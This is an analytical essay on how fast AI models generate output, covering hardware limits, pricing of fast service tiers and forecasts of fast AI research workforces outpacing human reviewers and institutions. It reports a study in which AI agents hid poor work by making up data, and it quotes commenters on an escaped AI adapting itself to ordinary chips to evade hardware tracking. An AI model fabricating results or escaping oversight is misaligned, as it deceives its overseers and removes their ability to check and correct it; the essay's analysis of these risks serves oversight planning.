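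If somebody takes an hour to notice a mistake, an instance will have done a full working day's work by then at a ratio of 8, and more than two working weeks' work at a ratio of 90. Either would be a lot to undo, but a person could read through a day's work the same afternoon.

### From tokens to finished tasks

A model that writes 14 times as fast finishes its work sooner, but by a smaller factor. Er reports that Ultrafast completed tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic office assignments such as legal briefs and engineering reports, 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, with no loss of quality. Cerebras ran this test itself and has a financial interest in the result because it sells chips.

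Much of the shortfall comes from tool calls, when a model stops writing and has another program do something, such as run a test, open a file or fetch a web page. A faster model doesn't speed up the other program, so Amdahl's law applies, with waiting in place of the work that must run in order. For a 14-fold increase in token speed to yield a 5.6-fold gain, generation must have taken 88% of the original time and everything else 12%. That 12% makes up nearly two-thirds of the fast run's time, and an infinitely fast model would finish the tasks only about nine times as fast as the standard one.

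But if the standard service really ran at 102 tokens a second, the increase was only about sevenfold, and the rest of the task took 5% of the original time. Even an infinitely fast model could then complete the task at most about 20 times faster than the standard service. Whether faster token output would still shorten office work a great deal depends partly on which standard speed is right, and Cerebras's published result does not settle that.

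On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the gain in completion time was again smaller than the gain in token speed. In Cerebras's test, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast generated tokens 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 but finished seven times as fast, taking 11 hours and 11 minutes compared with 78 hours and 27 minutes. This comparison is weaker than the one on office tasks because the models also differ in how much they write before answering, and each ran in its own company's software.

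A model that writes a lot of hidden reasoning before it answers can lose most of its speed advantage. When Artificial Analysis timed GPT-5.6 Sol in standard service, the first token of the answer appeared after 91.6 seconds, and the whole response took 96.5 seconds. The model wrote the answer in the last 4.9 seconds at 102 tokens a second, which comes to about 500 tokens, or under 400 words. It probably spent most of the wait on hidden reasoning, which at the same speed would come to some 9,000 tokens, or 7,000 words. Counting only the answer, the model produced about five tokens a second over the whole response, only a little faster than a person talks.

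A person also has to think before speaking, so that comparison understates the model's relative speed. But it explains why developers can shorten tasks without raising token speed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on OpenAI's follow-up to GDPval while scoring higher. Smaller models help too. Tamindir's *GPT-6.1 Terra Geldi, Sol'un Yarı Fiyatına 3 Kat Hızlı Çalışıyor* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-6.1 Terra finished tasks more than three times as fast on average as the company's two larger models, and roughly matched the largest, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of professional work. Those are OpenAI's results, and no outside tester has confirmed them.

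Work on a computer screen remains slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated times of about 40 minutes a task for Astra and about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. After each click, the model must wait for the program to respond before it can look again. OpenAI also updated Codex, the software that carries out the model's actions, and reports that the new model and the update together made another set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast.

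### Timing AI against people at work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI agents doing the same jobs in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents took 88% less time. They mostly wrote programs to do the work, even in design, where people used ordinary applications. The agents' work was also worse, and they sometimes hid this by making up data. A supervisor would gain little from receiving such work early, and might spend more time finding the invented data than the agent had saved.

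OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) reports a much larger gap. Experts took about 404 minutes per assignment on average and GPT-5 took about four and a half, a ratio of 90. Wang and colleagues' agents had to work through applications step by step, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies. But the ratio of 90 counts only the model's running time. OpenAI then added the time an expert needed to check the result, which averaged 109 minutes, and allowed for the model's failures. Graders judged GPT-5's work to be at least as good as the expert's in about 39% of cases.

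Let M be the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time and *w* the share of outputs that are good enough. Someone who lets the model try once and does the job personally if it fails needs, on average,

M + R + (1 − *w*) × H

With these figures, that comes to about 360 minutes, only 1.1 times as fast as the expert working alone. Someone who keeps asking the model until it succeeds needs (M + R)/*w*, or about 290 minutes, 1.4 times as fast as the expert. The older GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as the experts, but it failed so often that asking it until it succeeded took more than twice as long as doing the work without AI.

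A faster model would hardly change this. If GPT-5 had run 5.6 times as fast, each attempt and its review would have taken about 110 minutes instead of 114. An operator who reviews everything therefore has little reason to pay for speed, but one who reviews nothing gets each assignment in under a minute instead of four and a half. That operator may not learn which assignments are among the six in ten that are poor until somebody relies on them.

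The 90-fold figure matters most for harmful projects, because people who don't care about quality or consequences can skip the review. So can anyone who can tell at once whether the work has succeeded, such as a person trying to break into a computer.

### Nights and weekends

AI systems also gain time by running continuously. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an instance that runs nonstop at human pace does 4.2 working weeks in one. At 8.5 times human pace, the speed Wang and colleagues measured, it would do about 36. The 4.2 multiplier does not apply to work that people review, since reviewers work limited hours, and it assumes that the instance can keep going without getting stuck or running out of tasks.

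If nobody checks on an AI from six o'clock on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning, it can work unwatched for 63 hours. In that time, an instance at human pace could make about one and a half working weeks of progress on a plan, and one working eight and a half times as fast could make more than 13. Because AI can work around the clock, weekends give it more time before people respond, and a fast instance can do more with that time. A company that keeps staff on duty over the weekend, as hospitals and power stations do, avoids much of this delay.

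Faster models can also move work back into the hours when people are awake. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. With Ultrafast, OpenAI expects them to finish several rounds in a working day. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er says his tasks finish before he can turn to something else. If he reads each result before starting the next round, he checks the same amount of work each time and corrects mistakes several times a day instead of once. The danger grows if he instead runs all those rounds overnight and reads the results only in the morning.

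## What extra speed costs in chips and money

Customers pay several times the usual price per token for the fastest services, partly because making one instance faster reduces the total number of tokens that the same chips produce. The size of that loss determines how many slow instances an operator gives up to run one fast one.

### Where the time goes

A large language model consists of layers, often 80 or 100, each with its own weights. To produce one token, the chips pass numbers representing the text through every layer in order, multiplying them by each layer's weights.

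The chip has to do the arithmetic, which comes to about two operations per weight for every request in the batch.

For every token, a GPU also has to read the model's weights from memory chips beside the processor. Erdil calculates that the H100, an Nvidia chip that many data centres use, can read its full 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. If one H100 could hold it, reading it once would take about 42 milliseconds, so the model could write no more than 24 tokens a second for each request. The chip can do the arithmetic while it reads, and by its rated speeds the arithmetic takes less time than the reading until the batch reaches about 300 requests.

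When a model is spread over several chips, each chip works out part of a result, and the chips must combine the parts before any of them can start the next step. Sending the data takes time, and there is also a fixed delay before any data moves. On a machine with eight H100s, one of Nvidia's standard methods for combining results takes about 30 microseconds even if the result is a single byte.

### Trading copies for speed

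Steinhardt worked out in 2022 how much an operator could speed up a model by spreading it over more chips. Erdil explains the reasoning geometrically. Multiplying two matrices is like filling a cube with small multiplications, and the cube's faces are the numbers the chips must move. Cutting the cube in half along all three directions makes eight smaller cubes. Each has an eighth of the arithmetic, but its faces are a quarter of the original size.

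Eight chips can take one small cube each. If moving data limits their speed, they finish in a quarter of the time. The model then runs four times as fast on eight times as many chips, so each chip produces half as much as before. In general, cutting each side into *k* parts takes *k*³ times as many chips and runs the model *k*² times as fast, so output per chip falls by a factor of *k*.

With *k* = 5, an operator running 125 instances at 5 times human speed could use the same chips to run one instance at 125 times human speed. Total output would fall from 625 people's worth of work to 125, but the single instance could finish a project sooner. In the earlier example with one day of waiting, the 125 instances would need 5.1 days and the single instance would need 1.6.

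If the rule always held, an operator could reach any speed by accepting low enough output. Erdil set out to explain why nobody serves models that way.

### Why more GPUs stop helping

The rule leaves out the fixed delay in communication. Erdil's simplest model of a group of GPUs includes it:

time per token = L × 4 × 2 µs × (√G − 1) + R/G

L is the number of layers, G is the number of GPUs, and R is the time one GPU would need to read all the weights. The 4 comes from the four multiplications that a typical layer must do one after another. After each multiplication, about √G GPUs pass messages around a ring and back, and each hop takes about a microsecond. Adding GPUs shortens the reading time but increases the number of hops.

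The table applies this to the model with 70 billion weights, assuming it has 80 layers.

| GPUs | Reading weights | Waiting for messages | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 9 | 4.7 ms | 1.3 ms | 167 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

This model's top speed is 234 tokens a second, which it reaches with 26 GPUs. A single copy running on 400 GPUs would answer more slowly than one running on four. Erdil puts the maximum speed at 966 tokens a second for a model with eight billion weights and only 56 for GPT-4, based on an outside estimate of GPT-4's design.

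In this version, running at top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest possible service. Erdil considers that unrealistic because the formula puts no limit on how much data chips can send once a message starts. His full model includes a limit, so a fast service has to keep its messages small by handling fewer requests at once. The cost of each reading of the weights is then split among fewer requests, which raises the price per token much further.

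Two rules of thumb follow from the model. Speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Speed rises with the cube root of memory speed, so memory eight times as fast doubles it. The rule about size agrees closely with measurements from Google, whose PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Larger models tend to be more capable, so the models whose mistakes would matter most are usually the hardest to speed up.

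Operators can partly escape these limits with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one round, keeping those before the first one it rejects. Each round can then yield several tokens while needing only one reading of the weights and one set of messages. Erdil finds that this can double a large model's speed at no extra cost and with no loss of quality. The checking takes more arithmetic, but a fast service has unused arithmetic capacity.

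### The old limit of 50 tokens a second

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an earlier essay from when the H100 was Nvidia's newest AI chip, put the limit much lower. It disputes some people's argument that AI must think many orders of magnitude faster than humans because a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second and a synapse fires at most about 100 times.

The essay's author replied that no useful step takes a single tick. On an A100, the chip before the H100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100. A model with 100 layers and two multiplications in each needs 200 of the larger ones in a row, which takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

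This fairly described the services available at the time, but 50 tokens a second was never a physical limit. The 100 microseconds is the time for a multiplication that uses the chip efficiently, and an operator willing to waste some of the chip's capacity can split the work into smaller multiplications. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications would take under a millisecond, though matrices that small would hold only a tiny part of a large model. In 2024, Artificial Analysis recorded about 150 tokens a second for a model with 70 billion weights on Nvidia chips.

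### Keeping the weights on the chip

Other companies, such as Cerebras and Groq, reduce the reading time itself by building processors that store the weights on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that use them. This memory is far faster than a GPU's, but it takes up much more space per byte.

Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. According to Cerebras (2026), each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory with a total speed of 21 petabytes a second, roughly 6,400 times that of an H100's memory. At that speed, a wafer can read its entire memory in about two microseconds.

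GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts a run of consecutive layers on each of several wafers. The wafers exchange data only when a token's numbers move from one wafer to the next, whereas a group of GPUs that splits every layer has to combine results several times per layer. Different wafers can also work on different requests at the same time. Erdil finds that GPUs can't use this arrangement efficiently above about 42 tokens a second, because that is how often an H100 can read its whole memory. The equivalent limit for a wafer is thousands of times higher.

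Cerebras also says that beyond a certain point, adding GPUs makes a model slower, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells competing hardware. Erdil's independent mathematical model has the same turning point. Artificial Analysis measured close to 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware for a model with a trillion weights, well beyond what Erdil's formula allows for H100s.

This speed comes with less memory capacity. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would require 46 wafers or 25 H100s. Operators often store weights in less space, but the chips must also hold a record of the text so far for every request, and these records grow with the length of the text. A system short of memory can therefore serve fewer long conversations at once. Erdil singles out Groq's chips, whose very small memories force an operator to spread a model over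 many chips.

The supply of fast computing capacity is also limited. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a January 2026 agreement for Cerebras to provide OpenAI with 750 megawatts of this capacity in stages until 2028. OpenAI promised to admit more customers to Ultrafast as capacity grew.

A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued that an AI that escaped onto ordinary computers would run so slowly as to be "effectively dead", so governments should track the machines that can run models extremely fast. Another replied that a capable AI might redesign its software to suit older chips. The first commenter had million-fold speedups in mind, and tracking special hardware would miss many smaller ones. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI runs Astra Ultrafast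 at up to eight times the standard speed on Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100's. Harris, who works for Nvidia, credits the gain to software improvements but doesn't describe them.

### What companies charge for speed

Published prices give a rough exchange rate between running instances faster and running more of them. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens in standard service and $300 in Ultrafast, and the input price also rises sixfold. ITHome's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a report from OpenAI's developer conference, gives Ultrafast's speed in Codex as up to eight times standard, reaching 300 tokens a second. For customers who connect their own software and pay by the token, it is up to six times as fast.

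A fixed budget therefore buys one sixth as much output on Ultrafast. If each instance also runs six times as fast, the budget pays for one thirty-sixth as many instances at any moment, or one forty-eighth if each runs eight times as fast. Codex users have subscriptions, though, and don't pay these token prices directly.

OpenAI's intermediate tier gives up less for its extra speed. *Fast mode* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the standard price, so the same money buys half the output and, at the full 2.5-fold speed, a fifth as many instances. The table compares these prices with Steinhardt's rule. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it uses the 4.5-fold speed reported for subscribers, but customers who pay by the token may get a different speed.

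| Service | Speed, up to | Price | Output for the same money | Output under Steinhardt's rule | Instances for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | 2.5× | 2× | 50% | 63% | 1/5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 6× | 6× | 17% | 41% | 1/36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, to February 2027 | 4.5× | 3× | 33% | 47% | about 1/14 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 4.5× | 6× | 17% | 47% | 1/27 |

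Every tier costs more than Steinhardt's rule would suggest. Network delay probably explains some of the difference, and profit may explain some too.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* also offers up to 2.5 times the standard output speed, using the same model with the same abilities. For Claude Opus 5.5 it costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, half what OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra in Fast mode. Anthropic warns that the gain is mainly in output speed, not in the wait before the first token, so it helps little with short answers.

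Customers who can wait get a discount. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of its newest models for background work that it has up to two hours to finish, and 40% if it has up to eight. GPT-6 Astra costs half as much in OpenAI's batch service as in its standard one. The same million output tokens can cost $25 or $300, depending on how soon the customer needs them.

Suppose these prices reflected the chips involved, so that the same hardware could run either 36 standard instances or one at six times the speed. The fast instance would finish a project first if more than about one seventh of the thinking had to be done in order. In the project with one day of waiting, a quarter of the thinking must be done in order. If standard instances work at 4.5 times human speed, 36 of them would finish the project in 5.8 days and the fast one in 4.0. This lead is much smaller than in the earlier comparison,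 where both arrangements had the same total output.

### Why price is a poor guide to cost

OpenAI has announced that the price of Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Astra will rise on 1 March 2027 from three times the standard rate to six. The price list gives no indication that the service will change that day. OpenAI may simply be charging less at first to attract customers.

The speeds are also maximums. In its earlier price list for Fast mode, OpenAI promised large customers that GPT-5.6 Sol would normally exceed 80 tokens a second, less than the 102 that Artificial Analysis measured in standard service. A customer paying for Fast mode could therefore get much less than 2.5 times the usual speed without OpenAI breaking its promise.

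Competition also affects prices. Erdil found that companies serving open models, which anyone with the chips may run, charged less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. OpenAI decides who may sell its models, so it has more freedom to charge what customers will pay. When fast capacity is short, a high price also keeps demand down to what the company can serve.

Even when the price per token matches its cost, it can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. If a new model needs fewer tokens for the same work, each task costs less than the token price implies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both models need fewer tokens.

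These prices matter least to the AI companies. A company that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity and gives up whatever else the chips could have earned, but it doesn't pay its own markup. If the markup on speed is large, fast instances cost these companies less than their list prices.

### Who pays for speed

If GPT-6 Astra runs at about 37 tokens a second in standard service, as the Codex figures suggest, it needs 44 minutes to write 100,000 tokens, which cost $5. Ultrafast, at six times that speed, takes about seven minutes and costs $30. The extra $25 saves 37 minutes, or about $40 for each hour saved. Including input would raise this figure, since Ultrafast charges more for input too. A programmer or lawyer who would otherwise sit waiting can easily justify the expense, but someone who starts a job before going home has no reason to pay for the extra speed.

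OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* also recommends Ultrafast for interactive applications and coding, and tells customers not to run large data-processing jobs in Fast mode because they often don't need the speed. OpenAI's August preview lists uses in which somebody is waiting or the situation is changing: finding the cause of an outage, spotting suspicious payments, answering a shopper before they leave, and helping a caller without a long silence. Jane Street, a trading firm, was an early tester. Its representative didn't mention trading, but said developers could work alongside the model with more focus.

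So far, much of the demand for speed comes from people who watch the work as it happens. Slow, cheap service is usually good enough for jobs that run unattended all night, where a mistake has the most time to grow. At these prices, a company that wants a lot of unsupervised work done has more reason to run many instances than fast ones.

Races are the exception, because a rival can make an hour valuable even if nobody is waiting for the output. Trading firms already compete on speed, and a company defending its network has to act before the intruder does. AI developers also compete with one another. For everyone else, the temporary price of GPT-6.2 Astra makes extra speed easier to justify. If its standard speed is close to GPT-6 Astra's, saving an hour costs about $14 until the end of February.

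## Forecasts of a fast AI workforce

AI developers can use fast instances to build better AI, which most customers can't do. If AI systems did most of that research, each generation would help produce the next, and people would have to judge each new system before its successor arrived. Several forecasters have given separate estimates of how many instances would do this work and how fast each would run, so readers can work out roughly how much of the predicted acceleration comes from speed.

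### A language model in 2030

In his 2023 essay, Steinhardt's central estimate was that a language model in 2030 would think five times as fast as a person. He gave even odds that its speed would be between half and 20 times human speed.

He worked out the number of copies from the amount of computing used in training. Training GPT-3 took about as much computing as using it to write 900 billion tokens, which is 3,400 years of thinking at human speed. He expected training the 2030 model to take as much computing as 1.8 million years of such thinking, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. With the same computing power, the developer could run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, and each would do a year's work in 2.4 months.

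Steinhardt adds that the same organisation could instead have 360,000 copies each do a year's work in three days at 125 times human speed. That number of copies doesn't follow from his own rule for trading copies for speed, in which one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125. The 1.8 million copies would become 14,400, which would do 14,400 years of work in three days and need the full 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work. The slower copies would do five times as much work in that time, but only the faster ones could finish a year of dependent steps within a week.

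AI reached the speeds Steinhardt forecast earlier than he expected. Five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second on his scale, which is slower than GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service in 2026. Even 125 times human speed, about 1,040 tokens a second, is close to what Kimi K2.6 reached on Cerebras chips. But he was forecasting the speed that maximizes a chip's output, and commercial services may run faster than that, so his error was probably smaller than this comparison suggests. His forecast of the number of copies is harder to check, because published speeds don't show how many copies a company could run.

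Amodei's 2024 estimate, millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, falls between Steinhardt's two speeds.

### OpenBrain

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. OpenBrain uses each of its models to develop the next. The table shows the size and speed of its AI workforce, and how much faster the company improves its methods for training and running AI than people would without AI.

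| Stage of the story | Instances | Speed ratio | Pace of progress in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | 250,000 | not stated | 10 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | about 50 times |

In March, the 200,000 instances do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, or 1.5 million coders in all. This only quadruples the pace of research, because the company already has more programming than it can use and the model is still poor at choosing which experiments to run. In June, methods improve ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times as fast, because roughly half of normal progress comes from adding chips, and chips keep arriving at the usual rate. By September, a new model is better at AI research than any person, and the company has the equivalent of 15 million such researchers. Research speeds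 up only about 50 times, because the company lacks the chips to run all their experiments.

AI 2027 later splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain keeps going, the September model runs at 60 times human speed while it designs its successor. By mid-2028, a century has passed for that successor's workforce in six months, a speed ratio of about 200.

The speeds in 2027 come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025). He estimates that OpenBrain would use 6% of its computing power to run its AI researchers, and calculates how many copies that could run and how fast. In his example, 1,000 hypothetical chips could run 440,000 copies of a model with ten trillion weights at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. He had no strong reason to prefer either, so he assumed something in between, which gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies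 at 430 by the end of the year.

The story puts AI thinking at 30 times human speed, but how closely 230 tokens a second matches that depends on the measure of human thought. It is 17 times human speed on the scenario's own scale, which assumes that people think ten words a second, and 27 times on Steinhardt's. The number of copies is less certain than the speed, because it assumes that the leading company will have designed its own chip by 2027, with 200 times the memory speed of an H100. Thinking at 230 tokens a second no longer requires such a chip, since GPT-6 Astra could already reach 300 in late 2026 on Nvidia's existing hardware, though it may be a smaller model than Dean had in mind.

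When AI 2027 was published, its writers thought events could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than in the story, so it was not a firm prediction about 2027. In July 2025, they pushed back their median date for an AI that can do any coding task in AI research by a year and a half. By August 2026, when Lifland, one of the writers, discussed AI 2027 on a podcast, the group had published another scenario, AI 2040, which is set further ahead (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

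### Three imaginary companies

A workforce 50 times as fast as people may not make research 50 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate the gain by comparing three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time, a fifth of its staff and nobody better than a typical researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much time as NormalCorp and 50 times as many staff, all as good as the best people in the field. Each company can use the same total amount of computation, equal to ten million H100s running for a year.

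| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| H100-years for each year one researcher works | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Its figures for speed and number of researchers are essentially those of AI 2027, so the two forecasts aren't independent, although Greenblatt, the post's main author, says his own estimate gives similar numbers.

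He first asks how long NormalCorp would take to match the progress SlowCorp makes in its week, and guesses at most a tenth of its year, which would make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about the same size, so it should also give at least a tenfold gain, and his best guess is about 20. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be barely faster than today's companies has to explain why SlowCorp would be much slower than they are.

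Only part of the factor of 50 is thinking speed. It also includes a factor of three for working around the clock, and some allowance for AI instances coordinating better and handing simple tasks to weaker models. That leaves each instance thinking at most 17 times as fast as a human. Ultrafast is already well past that speed compared with condensed inner speech, and about halfway there compared with spelled-out thought.

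### What speed adds that numbers don't

Greenblatt and Lifland adjust for the work lost when a project is divided among more people by raising the factor by which staff grows to a power below one. They use 0.7 for the step from 800 people to 4,000 and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, because the losses grow with the size of the organisation. Five times as many people then count as about 3.1 times the labour (5^0.7), and 50 times as many count as about 3.2 times (50^0.3). Greenblatt and Lifland chose the staff sizes so that the two steps would be about equal in effective labour.

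Speed gets no such discount, because a researcher who thinks 50 times faster needs no more colleagues than before. With S for the increase in speed and N for the increase in staff,

effective labour = S × N^0.3

AutomatedCorp therefore has 50 × 3.2, or about 160 times the effective labour of NormalCorp. The guessed 20-fold gain is much lower because the computing power for experiments stays the same.

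Greenblatt and Lifland don't divide the factor of 20 between speed and staff, but a rough division is possible if progress rises as a fixed power of effective labour. That power would be about 0.59, since 162^0.59 is about 20. The extra speed would then multiply progress by 50^0.59, or about ten, and the extra staff would only double it.

If AutomatedCorp did the same amount of thinking with ten million researchers working at human pace, its effective labour would be about 10 times NormalCorp's (2,500^0.3). It would then make progress four times as fast as NormalCorp, instead of 20 times. Under Steinhardt's rule, the same chips could run about seven times as many slow instances, but that would raise the gain only to a little under six times.

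This is the clearest case in any of the forecasts for treating speed as more dangerous than numbers, and most of it depends on the exponent of 0.3. Greenblatt and Lifland chose a low exponent to be cautious about what a huge workforce could achieve, which makes speed look more effective by comparison. With an exponent of 0.7, the fast workforce would have about three times the effective labour of the ten million slow researchers, rather than 15 times. AI instances may well lose less productivity per worker than people do as their numbers grow, since copies with identical weights have no rival departments and can share notes in full. The calculation also attributes none of the 20-fold gain to AutomatedCorp's better researchers. Counting them would reduce the shares of both speed and numbers.

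### How far experiments hold research back

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that AI research mostly doesn't have to wait for factories or regulators, so a company could have a data centre full of extremely capable AI while the world outside had barely changed. The research does still have to wait for computers, because testing a new idea for training models requires training one.

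In AutomatedCorp, a researcher gets one H100-year of computing for each year of work, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that by then better methods will have greatly reduced the computing that experiments need. They guess that training a model about as good as GPT-4 might take 15,000 hours on one H100, or a week on 100 of them. But after a fifth of the chips are set aside to run the AI researchers, each researcher's share would be enough for only one such run about every 16 days, which would feel like two years at 50 times human speed. Researchers can pool their chips and run smaller tests, but most would still have far more ideas than they could try.

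A related objection is that AI companies are like farms. A farmer with the right amounts of land and water would lose most of the wheat with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little with a hundred times as much. Similarly, if a company already divides its budget sensibly between staff and chips, SlowCorp could be much slower than NormalCorp without AutomatedCorp being much faster. Greenblatt doubts that this makes a large difference, because the computing power available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and the field has kept making progress at every level. He argues that if chips and people had to balance within a narrow range, the field would have left that range long ago.

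One commenter on the post replied that those changes happened gradually, so companies had time to adapt, whereas SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 H100s per researcher and doesn't know how to use them. In a world that had always worked this way, companies would have learned to train models in a day and to automate the choice of settings. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by much less. Its unfamiliarity makes it look worse but is not evidence about AutomatedCorp, which has 50 years to adapt. The commenter could not guess how fast a well-adapted SlowCorp would be, and so drew no estimate from the comparison.

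This objection weakens the argument more than the one about farms does, because it removes part of the gap that produced the figure of ten. Greenblatt's best defence is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do, whose researchers are only as good as our typical ones, and who own as many chips. NormalCorp would look to them as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and the farm argument would lead them to expect it to gain little from its speed. He thinks they would be wrong, and that we have no special reason to believe faster thinking stops helping at our own speed. But the aliens' mistake is only as large as the difference between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and the size of that difference is what is disputed.

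Other commenters argued that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models matters most, because methods that work on small models often fail on big ones. That number has grown far less than ten-million-fold. One commenter asked whether anybody could have discovered how to make models reason or use tools by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to do either. Greenblatt suggested that a fast workforce could give up the advantage of size and improve smaller models instead. He estimated the loss at a little over four years' worth of improvements in methods, which a workforce making progress 20 times as fast would recover in under three months. The commenter thought this could work.

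### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews about a similar scenario with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated how long it would then take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

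| Researcher | Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' in under 4 months; 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years' in 1; 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 |

In the middle estimate, a 900-fold increase in thinking gave about a threefold speed-up. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a queue of tasks for chips. By Greenblatt and Lifland's exponents, the same workforce would improve its methods about 13 times as fast. If new chips supply half of normal progress and keep arriving at the usual rate, overall progress would be about seven times as fast, a faster pace than three of the five researchers expected over three to five years.

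Their estimates differed most on how much computing power better thinking could save. One researcher estimated that designing experiments without bugs would make experiments 5% faster, while two others estimated two to five times faster. Moving chips and people to the most valuable projects would speed up a whole project by 5% on one estimate and by 10 to 100 times on another. One researcher thought competent people already choose experiments about as well as anyone could, while another pointed out that AI could read the entire research literature, which no person can.

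The interviewers spoke to only five researchers, all of whom they already knew, so the sample can't represent the field. Forethought says their views are most typical of researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress. They also answered before AI agents did much of the programming at AI companies. A larger problem is that the scenario changed the speed and number of AI copies together, which makes it hard to judge the effect of speed alone. One researcher mentioned that adding engineers can slow a project down because they have to review one another's code. This is a reason to prefer faster copies to more copies, but the interviewers didn't ask the others which they would choose.

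In both the interviews and the company comparison, speed matters less as chips become scarcer, because more of the project is spent waiting. One researcher mentioned that finding better instructions and tools for existing models needs few chips. A fast instance could get through many rounds of this work in a day, which might produce a noticeably more capable system without any new training.

### Institutions at human pace

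Faster AI research can worsen other dangers because the people who check new systems don't speed up with it. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, human researchers at the company OpenBrain wake up each morning in June 2027 to find that the AI has made another week of progress overnight. When they propose ideas, they learn that the AI tested them in depth three weeks earlier and found them unpromising. They work in shifts around the clock to keep up. The best of them still contribute judgement about what to study, and research would slow by half without the humans, but by September they can barely follow the work.

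Some of that difficulty comes from the volume of text, which slow instances could produce too. But when a researcher's idea is three weeks out of date, the problem is speed, because the AI has moved on to questions that depend on answers the researcher hasn't seen.

The institutions around the company move even more slowly. In May 2027, the government gives everyone working on OpenBrain's models two months to get security clearances, which would be quick for a normal bureaucracy. The table shows how much AI methods would advance over various institutional response times, measured by how long people would have taken to make the same progress.

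| Time an institution takes | Research 4 times as fast | Research 10 times as fast | Research 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | about a year |
| Two months | 8 months | 20 months | over 8 years |
| One year | 4 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The last column is probably overstated, because in the scenario, research at that pace would soon reach the limits of the current kind of AI. At the middle estimate from the interviews, AI would advance during a two-month clearance by about as much as it ordinarily does in seven months. A regulator could test one model and find that a better one has already replaced it, though regulators already face a similar problem.

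An institution outside the company has the same two months whether research moves quickly because the AI instances are fast or because there are many of them. Speed worsens the institution's position only to the extent that it accelerates the research, and by Greenblatt and Lifland's figures, speed accounts for most of the acceleration.

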